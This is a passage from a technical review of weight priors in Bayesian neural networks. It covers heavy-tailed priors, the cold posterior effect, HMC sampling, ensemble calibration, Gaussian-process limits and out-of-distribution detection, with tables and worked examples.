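| Fully connected, MNIST | Heavy tails better | Heavy tails worse | About equal |
| Fully connected, FashionMNIST | Heavy tails better | Heavy tails better | Heavy tails worse |
| Convolutional, MNIST | Normal priors mostly better | Normal priors mostly better | Normal priors mostly better |
| Convolutional, FashionMNIST | Normal priors mostly better | No advantage for normal priors | Normal priors mostly better |
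| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Correlated normal best | Correlated normal best when cooled | Correlated normal best when cooled |

"Cooled" refers to cold posteriors, which Fortuin and colleagues also sampled. In the small convolutional networks, the priors performed almost the same under the ordinary posterior and differed mainly under colder ones. But in fully connected networks, heavy-tailed priors reduced error and NLL considerably under the ordinary posterior.

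The fully connected result on MNIST is the opposite of the 2020 result, in which the normal prior was the most accurate. The scale of the priors is one likely reason. Accuracy in the 2020 study fell as the prior's standard deviation rose, and all four priors were much wider than He's rule recommends. The 2020 networks were also far smaller.

The priors ranked in broadly the same order in networks with two to four layers, with other activation functions, and when Fortuin and colleagues made the prior variance four times larger or smaller. The advantage of heavy tails in fully connected networks is therefore unlikely to come from a modest difference in spread, an explanation that the 2020 experiment could not rule out.

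On FashionMNIST, the fully connected network with the best NLL was not the best at OOD detection. The 2020 experiment had a similar conflict on influenza.

Nearly all the BNNs had better NLL, calibration and OOD detection than a single network trained with SGD, although the SGD network often had a similar error rate. As in the comparison with dropout, using a BNN at all mattered more than which reasonable prior was used.

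Later evidence on convolutional networks is more favourable to heavy tails. *Feature Preserving Shrinkage on Bayesian Neural Networks via the R2D2 Prior* (2025) tested a shrinkage prior that, like the Dirichlet priors of Arnstad and colleagues, divides a total variance among the weights. AlexNet, an older convolutional network, classified images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet better with this prior than with existing BNN designs, and occasionally better than its non-Bayesian version. Under a normal prior, the largest filters picked up patterns in the images but were noisy. These results concern predictive performance, so they do not contradict the mixed findings on calibration and OOD detection, but they suggest that a prior with adaptive scales can help where a plain Laplace or Student-t prior does not.

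### Regression and variational inference

Fortuin and colleagues also tested the priors on nine standard regression datasets, using fully connected networks with hidden layers of 64 nodes. The table gives the median squared error, with the lowest value for each dataset in bold.

| Dataset | Normal | Laplace | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.061 | **0.052** | 0.056 |
| Concrete | 0.802 | 0.963 | **0.729** |
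| Energy | **0.00071** | 0.00076 | 0.00150 |
| Kin8nm | 1.520 | 0.977 | **0.958** |
| Naval | **1.147** | 1.241 | 1.679 |
| Power | 0.287 | 0.156 | **0.149** |
| Protein | 1.297 | **1.151** | 1.259 |
| Wine | 0.618 | 0.675 | **0.604** |
| Yacht | **0.00056** | 0.00061 | 0.00060 |

The regression results are too unreliable to show whether the priors differ. The Student-t prior did best on four datasets, the normal on three and the Laplace on two. Fortuin and colleagues concluded that the choice mattered little, although the normal prior's error on the power dataset was almost twice that of either heavy-tailed prior. $\hat{R}$ was between 1.5 and 2.5, so the chains were far from agreement, and different runs of the sampler might have changed the ranking.

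In another replication, they trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 using variational inference, approximating the posterior with an independent normal distribution for each weight. All the priors performed similarly, and every measure except calibration was far worse than with sampling. They suggest that this approximation is too rigid for the prior to have much effect.

### The cold posterior effect

Fortuin and colleagues were also trying to explain why BNNs often predict better when their posterior is artificially sharpened. A cold posterior raises the ordinary one to a power:

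$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}, \qquad T < 1$$

At $T = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and as $T$ approaches zero the distribution concentrates on the posterior mode. With a normal prior, setting $T = 0.1$ is equivalent to using ten copies of the training data and a tenth of the prior variance. In the earlier one-weight example with an estimate of 4 and an N(0, 1) prior, the posterior mean stays at 3.2, while the standard deviation falls from 0.45 to 0.14.

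Wenzel and colleagues named the cold posterior effect, in which lowering the posterior's temperature below 1 improves predictions. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary posterior ($T = 1$) predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD. Temperatures below 0.1 clearly improved accuracy and negative log-likelihood, and even $T = 0.0001$ beat both the ordinary posterior and SGD. For a network that classified film reviews by sentiment, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Several earlier research groups had cooled their posteriors without drawing much attention to it, one of them because of a programming mistake.

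If the prior and likelihood are right, $T = 1$ should give the best predictions on average. Wenzel and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic data generated by networks drawn from the prior. A cold posterior effect on real data therefore suggests a fault in the prior, the likelihood or the posterior approximation.

Cooling improves some uncertainty estimates and worsens others. In Fortuin and colleagues' fully connected networks with a normal prior, it worsened OOD detection on both datasets and improved calibration only on FashionMNIST. Cooling also worsened OOD detection in their small convolutional networks but improved it in ResNet-20. It worsened calibration on CIFAR-10, whereas Wenzel and colleagues had found that it improved ECE. A temperature chosen for accuracy may therefore work poorly for OOD detection.

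### Is the prior at fault?

The fully connected networks provide the best evidence that a normal prior can cause the cold posterior effect. With heavy-tailed priors, $T = 1$ was about the best temperature, and cooling sometimes made the predictions worse.

The convolutional results show that the absence of a cold posterior effect does not prove that a prior is good. Heavy-tailed priors also removed the effect in the small networks, but only because cooling made those networks worse, whereas it improved networks with normal priors. In ResNet-20, the correlated prior improved predictions but made the effect larger, because it helped most at low temperatures.

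Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, tested the prior by varying the amount of data, because a prior matters more when the dataset is small. They trained ResNet-20 with an N(0, 1) weight prior and no data augmentation on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. $T = 1$ was close to optimal with the full training set, but a cold posterior effect appeared with random subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 images and was stronger in smaller subsets.

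In a toy problem with two overlapping clusters of points, where the best boundary is a straight line, the cold posterior also gave a simpler boundary than the ordinary posterior did. Noci and colleagues suggest that standard normal priors may give too much weight to complicated functions.

### Is the likelihood at fault?

Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, attributes most of the effect to the way researchers assemble image datasets. Suppose that $S$ people label each image independently and the dataset includes only images on which they all agree. The probability that all of them choose label $y$ is

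$$p(y \mid x, w)^S,$$

so the likelihood should count each label $S$ times. The usual likelihood counts it once. For example, if one network gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, a single label favours the first network by a factor of 1.5. Agreement among five people favours it by a factor of 7.6. A cold posterior strengthens the likelihood in the same way. It also sharpens the prior, but with a normal prior a larger prior variance can compensate for that.

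Aitchison tested this theory on photographs of galaxies, each labelled by about 50 volunteers. One dataset contained 12,500 random galaxies, and the other contained the 12,500 on which volunteers agreed most. Lowering the temperature improved test error and NLL by a factor of about three on the high-agreement galaxies but by only about 20% on the random ones. In another test, adding random errors to CIFAR-10 labels removed the benefit of lower temperatures and eventually reversed it.

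A third test used about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The cold posterior effect was strong when the network trained on one label per image and almost vanished when it trained on all of them. This support is weaker because, as Aitchison acknowledges, counting all the labels strengthens the likelihood much as cooling does.

In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) argue that common BNN priors imply much noisier labels than those in datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR, which are so clean that labelling the same image again would teach us little. Lowering the posterior temperature partly corrects this mismatch. For Gaussian process regression, which puts a prior directly on functions, they show that the posterior at any positive temperature is the exact posterior under some modified prior, so a problem attributed to the temperature can equally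 be attributed to the prior. This equivalence does not carry over to classification.

Noci and colleagues challenged the curation theory. They found no cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, which are both curated, when they used the full dataset without augmentation. When they simulated curation using trained networks as labellers, curating only the training set produced no cold posterior effect, but curating the test set as well did. Cooling may therefore help partly because confident predictions score better on a test set without ambiguous images. In practice, a classifier will also be given ambiguous images, for which the extra confidence could be harmful.

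Aitchison's experiments used 2,500 or 10,000 training images, and small datasets can produce the effect by themselves. However, the two galaxy datasets were the same size, so dataset size does not explain the difference between them.

### Data augmentation

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of each image. Fortuin et al. shifted CIFAR-10 images by a few pixels and flipped half of them from left to right. Izmailov et al. argued that the cold posterior effect is largely a by-product of augmentation. When they turned augmentation off in Wenzel et al.'s ResNet-20 experiment, the effect disappeared. Fortuin et al. and Noci et al. obtained nearly the same result.

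It is unclear how much evidence augmented copies of an image provide. Ten versions of one cat photograph contain more information than a single version but less than ten different photographs. The usual likelihood counts them as one image, so cooling the posterior may correct for the evidence this leaves out. Another view is that augmentation belongs in the prior, because it expresses the belief that a flipped cat is still a cat.

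*On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) reports that data augmentation changes how much label noise the model assumes, and that cooling the posterior can correct this. The noisy Dirichlet model, whose likelihood represents label noise explicitly, showed no cold posterior effect even with augmentation.

Noci and colleagues concluded that augmentation is sufficient but not necessary to cause the cold posterior effect, since the effect also appeared on small subsets of SVHN without augmentation. They also produced it by simulating data curation, so a single explanation is unlikely to cover every case.

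### Later explanations

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that a wrong prior or likelihood causes the cold posterior effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the data less closely than it should. Among these explanations, too strong a prior, too much assumed label noise and undercounted augmented images could all lead to underfitting. Lowering the temperature then gives the data more weight.

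The effect also occurs outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports it in Bayesian deep Q-learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Performance was better at lower temperatures in a set of small video games. Agreement between human labellers cannot explain this result, because the training uses rewards instead of labels.

Researchers still disagreed about the cold posterior effect in 2026. Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of it to data augmentation and the choice of likelihood, and do not see it as a reason to abandon simple normal priors. Arnstad and colleagues list a possible reduction in the effect as one advantage of heavy-tailed priors.

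*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect can arise even when both the prior and the likelihood are correct. Variational inference with independent normal distributions usually understates uncertainty about the weights. For linear regression, however, the paper proves that this method does not, on average, understate the variance of predictions at the training inputs and can overstate it.

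For example, take a model with two weights, N(0, 1) priors and a noise variance of 1. Five training inputs are at (1, 1) and five at (−1, −1). The data determine the sum of the weights well but provide no information about their difference. Independent distributions cannot represent this, so the approximation gives the same variance in both directions:

| Test input | Exact variance | Variational variance | Temperature that corrects it |
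|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), like the training data | 0.095 | 0.182 | 0.52 |
| (1, −1), unlike the training data | 2 | 0.182 | 11 |

A cold posterior corrects the predictions on familiar inputs, but predictions on unfamiliar inputs need a temperature above 1. Odgers and colleagues observed the same pattern experimentally. This pattern cannot explain the cold posterior effect in studies that used sampling, but it does show why tuning a variational network only on familiar data is dangerous. In the example, a temperature of 0.52 would reduce the variance at (1, −1) to 0.095, about 1/21 of the correct value.

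## Prior scale and shape under near-exact sampling

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* provides the strongest evidence that the weight prior matters little. Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on networks of practical size, including a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and a network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The scale of a normal prior had little effect unless the prior was very narrow, and priors of three different shapes gave almost the same accuracy and ECE. However, Izmailov and colleagues measured OOD detection under only one prior.

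### Separating the prior from the sampler

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) raises the question of whether the details of a prior matter, since rough posterior approximations and very large datasets both weaken their effect. A rough approximation can hide a real difference between priors, as Fortuin and colleagues suspected variational inference did. It can also create a false difference if one prior is easier to sample than another.

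Liang, Lukens and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo*, show how large such errors can be. They trained a network on 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 0 to 7, using a normal prior with variance 0.1. A long HMC run reached 93.6% accuracy, but HMC with only 160 passes through the training data reached 78.4%. This 15-point loss is almost five times the largest accuracy gap between priors in the 2020 experiment. When they centred the prior on weights from ordinary training and cut its variance to a tenth, the short run reached 93.0%. Judged by the short runs alone, the second prior would seem far better, although the first reached 93.6% with enough sampling.

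Izmailov and colleagues reduced this problem by using full-batch HMC, which avoids the errors of stochastic-gradient sampling. They compared the priors without data augmentation or a cold posterior, so neither affected the results.

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* matched the length of each HMC path to the prior. For a normal distribution with standard deviation $\alpha$, an HMC trajectory oscillates with a period of $2\pi\alpha$. After a quarter of this period, $\pi\alpha/2$, its position depends only on the random initial momentum, not on its starting point. The prior variance for the main CIFAR-10 run was 1/5, so $\alpha$ was 0.447 and the path length was 0.702. With a step size of 0.00001, each path took 70,248 steps, and each step required a pass through all 40,960 training images. The whole run took more than 60 million passes.

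### Did the chains converge?

In their main experiments, Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains on each dataset and calculated $\hat{R}$ for the predicted probabilities on the test set. $\hat{R}$ was below 1.1, a looser limit than the common 1.01, for about 91% of these probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. Some individual weights had very large $\hat{R}$ values, so the chains had not explored the same regions of weight space. This matters less for predictions because many different weight settings produce the same function.

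They also compared one CIFAR-10 chain with the other two combined. The two sets of samples gave the same top label to 94.0% of test images, so the label still depended on the chain for the other 6%. Variational inference agreed with HMC on only 88.8%.

These checks do not directly cover the prior comparisons, because each comparison used a single, much shorter chain. Izmailov and colleagues did find that splitting the same computation across two or three chains improved predictions only slightly. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit from extra chains in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, where predictions kept improving up to about 10 to 20 chains in both a fully connected and a convolutional network.

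### From narrow to wide priors

Izmailov and colleagues tested several variances for a normal prior, drawing 40 samples from one chain for each. On both CIFAR-10 and IMDB, a very small variance restrained the weights too strongly and made predictions worse. A very large variance did much less harm. At every variance they tried, the BNN predicted better than a single network trained with SGD.

In the 2020 experiment, by contrast, accuracy fell steadily as the prior's standard deviation rose. Its networks were far smaller, and its random-walk sampler may have performed worse with wide priors.

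The CIFAR-10 network also has normalisation layers that make it less sensitive to the prior's scale. These layers divide each filter's output by its root-mean-square over the image. Doubling a filter's weights doubles both the output and its root-mean-square, so the normalised output hardly changes. For these filters, normal priors of any scale imply nearly the same distribution over functions. The scale still matters in the last layer, but the sweep is a weaker test of scale than it would be without normalisation. Normalisation does not explain the IMDB result, because that network had no such layers.

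The predictions were stable even though the weights themselves depended heavily on the prior. For most weights, the posterior standard deviation was close to the prior's. Kobialka and colleagues explain how this can happen using a linear network with one input and $M$ hidden nodes:

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{1,m}\,w_{2,m}\,x$$

Suppose the data fix the slope, the sum of the products $w_{1,m}w_{2,m}$, at $\beta$. Under independent $N(0, \tau^2)$ priors, each weight has a posterior mean of zero and a variance that approaches $\tau^2$ as the number of nodes $M$ grows. The two weights of a node have covariance $\beta/M$. With $\beta = 1$, $\tau = 1$ and 100 nodes, their correlation is only about 0.01, so any single weight looks as if it came from the prior, even though the 100 products add up to exactly 1. Doubling $\tau$ would roughly double the spread of every weight without changing the slope.

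### How overconfident networks can have a calibrated average

Izmailov and colleagues suggest that very wide priors did little harm because predictions were averaged over many networks. A wide prior favours networks whose class probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Such networks can fit the training labels, so the data do not rule them out. Once the probabilities are this extreme, widening the prior further can hardly change them. Each network may be overconfident, but if the networks make different mistakes, their average can still be well calibrated.

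For example, suppose five networks classify 1,000 film reviews, each giving its chosen label a probability of 0.99. All five agree on half of the reviews. On the other half, four choose one label and the fifth chooses the other, so the majority label's average probability is $(4 \times 0.99 + 0.01)/5 = 0.794$.

| Reviews | Networks choosing the majority label | Confidence of the average | Majority label correct | Accuracy of the average |
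|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 of 5 | 0.990 | 495 | 0.990 |
| 500 | 4 of 5 | 0.794 | 397 | 0.794 |

The average has an accuracy of 89.2% and an ECE of zero. The individual networks are always 99% confident but are right on only 83.3% of reviews on average.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derived the size of this effect for two classes. Let $y$ be 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and let $p$ be the predicted probability of "positive". Their score is

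$$\text{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\bigr],$$

which is zero for a calibrated classifier and positive for an overconfident one. For $K$ networks with equal weight and average prediction $\bar{p}$, their result is equivalent to

$$\text{DC}(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{DC}(p_k) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Var}_k(p_k)\bigr].$$

In the example, the individual networks score 0.154 on average. The variance between networks is 0.154 on the half of the reviews where they disagree and zero on the rest. Averaging therefore lowers the score by $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.154 = 0.154$, to zero.

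Averaging reduces confidence even when the networks are not overconfident. If the majority label had been correct on all 500 disputed reviews, a confidence of 0.794 would have been much too low. Mixup, a form of data augmentation that blends pairs of images and their labels, typically makes networks underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery found that averaging Monte Carlo dropout predictions from networks trained with mixup raised ECE on CIFAR-100 from 4.9% to 9.1%. The HMC average on CIFAR-10 was also somewhat underconfident.

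*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) proves that if each network's overall confidence matches its accuracy, and the same is true of their averaged predictions, then averaging cannot improve on the networks' mean accuracy. The reason is that the top probability of an average cannot exceed the mean of the individual top probabilities. So if a calibrated average is more accurate than its members, as in the example, the members must be overconfident on average.

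The argument also holds only if there is enough data to make the networks disagree where they should. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) considers networks that estimate which settings of a simulator produced an observation. With a normal weight prior, their average prediction is not calibrated before training, and the paper argues that we cannot expect a small amount of data to correct this.

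### Three prior shapes on film reviews

Izmailov and colleagues also compared a normal prior with a logistic prior and a mixture of two normals on IMDB, drawing 80 samples from one chain for each. The normal and logistic priors both had a variance of 1/40 (a standard deviation of 0.158), so they differed only in shape. The mixture combined normals with variances of 1/40 and 1/160, so it was narrower overall.

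| Prior | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.866 | 0.029 | 0.311 |
| Mixture of normals | 0.863 | 0.025 | 0.317 |
| Logistic | 0.869 | 0.024 | 0.304 |

The logistic prior was best on all three measures, but only by a little. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* has 25,000 test reviews. If Izmailov and colleagues used all of them, the accuracy gap between the logistic and normal priors is 75 reviews. An accuracy of 0.866 then has a standard error of

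$$\sqrt{\frac{0.866 \times 0.134}{25{,}000}} = 0.0022.$$

If we treat the two accuracies as independent, their difference has a standard error of 0.0030. The gap of 0.003 is one standard error, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes as very weak evidence. The gap of 0.006 between the logistic and mixture priors is about two standard errors, but it is the largest gap among three comparisons. The differences in ECE are similarly small, at most 0.005.

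*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a paired comparison when two models answer the same questions, because its standard error is usually smaller. With two classes, the paired standard error is about $\sqrt{d/25{,}000}$, where $d$ is the share of reviews that the two networks label differently. Izmailov and colleagues did not report $d$, but if it were 5%, the standard error would be 0.0014 and the gap of 0.003 would be about two standard errors.

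Even a paired test would not account for the randomness of the sampler. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of HMC runs with the same prior had a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points, close to the 0.3-point gap on IMDB. Running another chain for each prior could therefore have changed the ranking. The results are stronger evidence that the priors perform similarly than that the logistic prior is best.

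The logistic prior's tails are also only moderately heavy. With scale $s$, the prior's pull towards zero is $\tanh(w/2s)/s$, which grows with the weight at first and then levels off at $1/s$. Several priors in this table have a standard deviation of 1, including the Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom that Fortuin and colleagues used.

| Prior | Pull at $w = 0.1$ | Pull at $w = 1$ | Pull at $w = 4$ | Probability of a weight beyond ±4 |
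|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.10 | 1 | 4 | 0.006% |
| Logistic | 0.16 | 1.31 | 1.81 | 0.14% |
| Laplace | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.35% |
| Student-t | 0.40 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.62% |

The logistic prior pulls small weights toward zero much as a normal prior does, and it pulls large weights with a nearly constant force, as a Laplace prior does. Under Student-t and Cauchy priors, the pull on large weights is weaker the larger they are. The IMDB comparison did not test any prior with this property.

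### Architecture and the weight prior

From these results, Izmailov and colleagues conclude that architecture matters much more than the weight prior in determining which functions are probable before training. However, they kept the architecture fixed on each dataset while they varied the prior, so they did not compare the size of the two effects. Fortuin and colleagues' results are consistent with an important role for architecture, since heavy-tailed priors improved accuracy in fully connected networks but mostly not in convolutional ones.

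Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*, used full-batch HMC to fit fully connected networks to four data points. Raising the variance of a normal prior from 0.1 to 1 and then 10 visibly increased the uncertainty between the points, while the networks still fit the points well. When the variance was too small, the uncertainty collapsed. Adding hidden layers or widening them also increased uncertainty.

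They then used BNNs to search for the maximum of a function that can be evaluated only a few times, which requires good uncertainty estimates where there is no data. On three synthetic problems, larger prior variances tended to work best, while the best width and depth depended on the problem. With so few data points, the prior's scale clearly affected the uncertainty estimates. Its small effect on CIFAR-10 and IMDB may therefore depend on having tens of thousands of training examples and test examples similar to them.

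### OOD detection under one prior

Izmailov and colleagues tested OOD detection with the ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, using a normal prior with variance 1/5. The OOD images were photographs of other objects from CIFAR-100 and of house numbers from SVHN. They based HMC's uncertainty score on its confidence in the top class.

They compared HMC with a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of networks trained from different random starts, and with two specialised detectors. ODIN rescales the network's confidence and slightly alters each image to make familiar and unfamiliar inputs easier to separate. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the network's features for an image lie from those of the training classes.

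| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

HMC did about as well as ODIN on CIFAR-100, whose images resemble the training data more closely. On SVHN, it was slightly better than the deep ensemble but much worse than both specialised detectors. In about one of every eight pairs, it was more confident about a house number than about a familiar photograph, compared with one in 111 for the Mahalanobis detector. (The same BNN also did poorly on corrupted versions of familiar photographs.)

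All the HMC results in this table used the same prior, so they do not show whether another scale or shape would have detected more OOD images. The stable accuracy and calibration in the other experiments cannot show this either. Averaging lowers confidence only where the networks disagree. For example, if every posterior sample gives the label "truck" to a photograph from an unseen class, with a probability of 0.99 under a wide prior and 0.80 under a narrow one, the averages are also 0.99 and 0.80. With a confidence threshold of 0.95, only the network with the wide prior would wrongly accept the photograph as in-distribution.

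The HMC study therefore does not contradict the 2020 influenza result, where the priors performed almost equally well on known subtypes but very differently on unseen ones.

Izmailov and colleagues also did not vary the centre of the prior, which was always zero, whereas Raina and Schmah centred theirs on pretrained weights for CIFAR-10.

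## Priors that fit the same data and disagree elsewhere

Priors that work equally well on familiar data can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning showed this using a one-dimensional regression problem with training points in a few short intervals. They used HMC to fit the same network twice with normal priors, once with each weight's variance divided by the width of the layer that feeds it and once without that scaling. Both posteriors fit the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data was very different.

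If the prior variance of the output weights is not divided by the number of hidden units, an output that sums over 100 units has ten times the prior standard deviation. The training data constrain the output near the training points, but much of the prior's spread remains elsewhere.

### What survives in a wide network

Consider a network with one hidden layer of $H$ units and no output bias:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{H} w_j\,h_j(x)$$

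Here $h_j(x)$ is the value of hidden unit $j$ after its activation function, and each output weight $w_j$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/H$. The terms are independent under the prior because each unit has its own weights. By the central limit theorem, their sum approaches a normal distribution as $H$ grows, whatever the shape of the prior on $w_j$, provided that its variance is finite. The outputs at several inputs also become jointly normal, with covariance

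$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[h(x)\,h(x')\bigr].$$

A distribution over functions that has this property is a Gaussian process, and $k$ is its kernel. Radford Neal derived this limit for one hidden layer, and later researchers extended it to deeper networks.

The kernel depends on the output weights' prior only through its variance. If the uniform, normal, Laplace and truncated Cauchy priors had the same variance, they would all imply the same distribution over functions in the limit. In a deeper network, this applies to all weights that take their input from a wide hidden layer.

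The untruncated Cauchy prior is an exception because its variance is infinite. The Cauchy distribution is a scale mixture of normals, so each weight is normal given its own random variance $v_j$. Given these variances, the output is a Gaussian process with covariance $\sum_j v_j h_j(x)h_j(x')$. Under a finite-variance prior, this sum converges to a fixed value as the layer widens. Under a Cauchy prior, a few units with very large variances dominate the sum, so it stays random at any width. The limit is then a mixture of Gaussian processes, a form that Castillo and Egels also cite for heavier-tailed weights.

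The networks in the four-prior experiment had hidden layers of only about 5 to 20 units, few enough that the shape of the weight prior still affects the shape of the output distribution. We can measure this effect with kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer of $H$ units, normal input weights and no biases, the output has a kurtosis of $3 + (6\kappa - 3)/H$, where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis of the prior on the output weights.

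| Prior on output weights | 5 units | 20 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.6 | 3.4 | 3.01 |
| Normal | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.02 |
| Cauchy, cut off at 5 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 3.02 |
| Laplace | 9.6 | 4.7 | 3.03 |

The four priors are nearly indistinguishable by this measure with 1,000 units, but with five units, a Laplace prior makes extreme outputs much more common than a uniform prior of the same variance does.

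The shape of the prior can also matter in the first layer of a very wide network. The number of inputs does not grow with the width, so $\mathbb{E}[h(x)h(x')]$ depends on the whole distribution of the first-layer weights. For example, suppose each hidden unit computes $\cos(vx + b)$ and the biases $b$ are widely spread. The prior correlation between the outputs at two inputs a distance $\Delta$ apart is then the average of $\cos(v\Delta)$ over the prior on $v$. With a standard deviation of 1, a normal prior gives $e^{-\Delta^2/2}$ and a Laplace prior gives $1/(1+\Delta^2/2)$. At a distance of 3, these correlations are 0.01 and 0.18, so a training point has more influence on distant predictions under the Laplace prior.

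An untruncated Cauchy(0, 1) prior gives a correlation of $e^{-|\Delta|}$. At a distance of 0.1, the correlation is 0.90, compared with 0.995 for the normal prior, so the functions under the Cauchy prior are much more jagged.

### Why uncertainty need not grow away from the data

The kernel determines how far the information from a training point reaches. The most common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which depends only on the distance between two inputs:

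$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2l^2}\right)$$

The length scale $l$ sets how quickly the correlation fades. After one observation at $x_1$ with noise variance $s^2$, the variance of the function at a new input $x_*$ is

$$k(x_*,x_*) - \frac{k(x_*,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)+s^2}.$$

Far from $x_1$, the second term vanishes, leaving only the prior variance. Under an RBF kernel, the prior variance is the same everywhere, so the function is uncertain wherever there are no data.

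The kernel of a wide ReLU network works differently. With one hidden layer and no biases, it is proportional to

$$\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x'\rVert\,\bigl(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\bigr),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two inputs. This table uses a single training point at (1, 0), a noise variance of 0.02 and an RBF length scale of 1. Both kernels have a prior variance of 1 at the training point.

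| Test input | Distance from training point | Standard deviation, RBF | Standard deviation, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 2 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| (−1, 0) | 2 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The inputs (3, 0) and (−1, 0) are equally far from the training point (1, 0), but the ReLU network's uncertainty is much lower at (3, 0). Without biases, tripling an input triples the output, so the observation at (1, 0) nearly determines the output at (3, 0). The output at the origin is also always zero without biases, so the uncertainty is lower there than at the training point. Biases weaken these effects, but the uncertainty still depends on the input's direction and length as well as its distance from the training point.

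Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) first made this argument in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* They compared the RBF case to kernel density estimation, which estimates how common each kind of input is by placing a small bump at every data point and adding the bumps. The posterior variance under an RBF kernel is roughly a constant minus such an estimate, so it is high for rare inputs. They found no similar justification for the ReLU kernel.

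D'Angelo and Henning tested the kernels on 20 training points from two clusters in a plane, and on 50 points from two concentric rings. With an RBF kernel, the model was uncertain in the empty centre of the rings and in the gap between them. Wide ReLU networks also solved the regression task, but their uncertainty did not follow the location of the data.

To check that these results did not depend on infinite width, they sampled finite networks with HMC, using hidden layers of 5 or 100 units for the two-cluster data. The uncertainty already resembled that of the corresponding Gaussian process at moderate widths. In a classification version of the two-cluster task, posterior samples of the ReLU network also agreed in some regions without training data. Replacing the ReLUs with cosine or radial units made the uncertainty follow the data more closely, so changing the architecture could fix the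 fault in these small problems.

### The advantage disappears on images

D'Angelo and Henning also split MNIST into five pairs of digits, such as 0 and 1, and trained a Gaussian process on 1,000 images from one pair at a time. They treated the two labels as the numbers −1 and 1, which allowed exact inference. The OOD inputs were either the other eight digits or pictures of clothes from FashionMNIST. The table gives averages over the five pairs.

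| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, length scale 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, length scale 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The RBF kernel had no clear advantage over the ReLU kernel at detecting OOD images. The differences on other digits were small compared with the variation between digit pairs (standard deviation about 0.06). D'Angelo and Henning attribute the result to the RBF kernel measuring distance pixel by pixel. Some OOD images were closer to the training digits than some test digits were, so no length scale could put all the test digits inside the region of low uncertainty and all the OOD images outside it.

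The three RBF priors in the table differ in accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, but their AUROC for clothes ranges from 0.893 to 0.990. Someone who chose the length scale by accuracy on familiar digits would learn almost nothing about this difference.

For the ReLU kernel, the inputs with the lowest uncertainty barely looked like digits. D'Angelo and Henning suggest testing a network by searching for inputs about which it is certain and checking whether they resemble the training data. Tests on chosen OOD datasets can cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

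Despite these results, BNNs can be useful OOD detectors in practice. Raina and Schmah found that they detected OOD inputs better than ordinary networks did on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. But any such advantage has to come from a prior and an architecture that make posterior samples disagree more on OOD inputs than on in-distribution ones.

### A better prior can be a worse detector

A prior that improves predictions can also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. D'Angelo and Henning illustrate this with 35 noisy observations of a sine wave at inputs between 0 and 12.5, or about two full periods. They compared the RBF kernel with a periodic kernel, under which functions repeat exactly:

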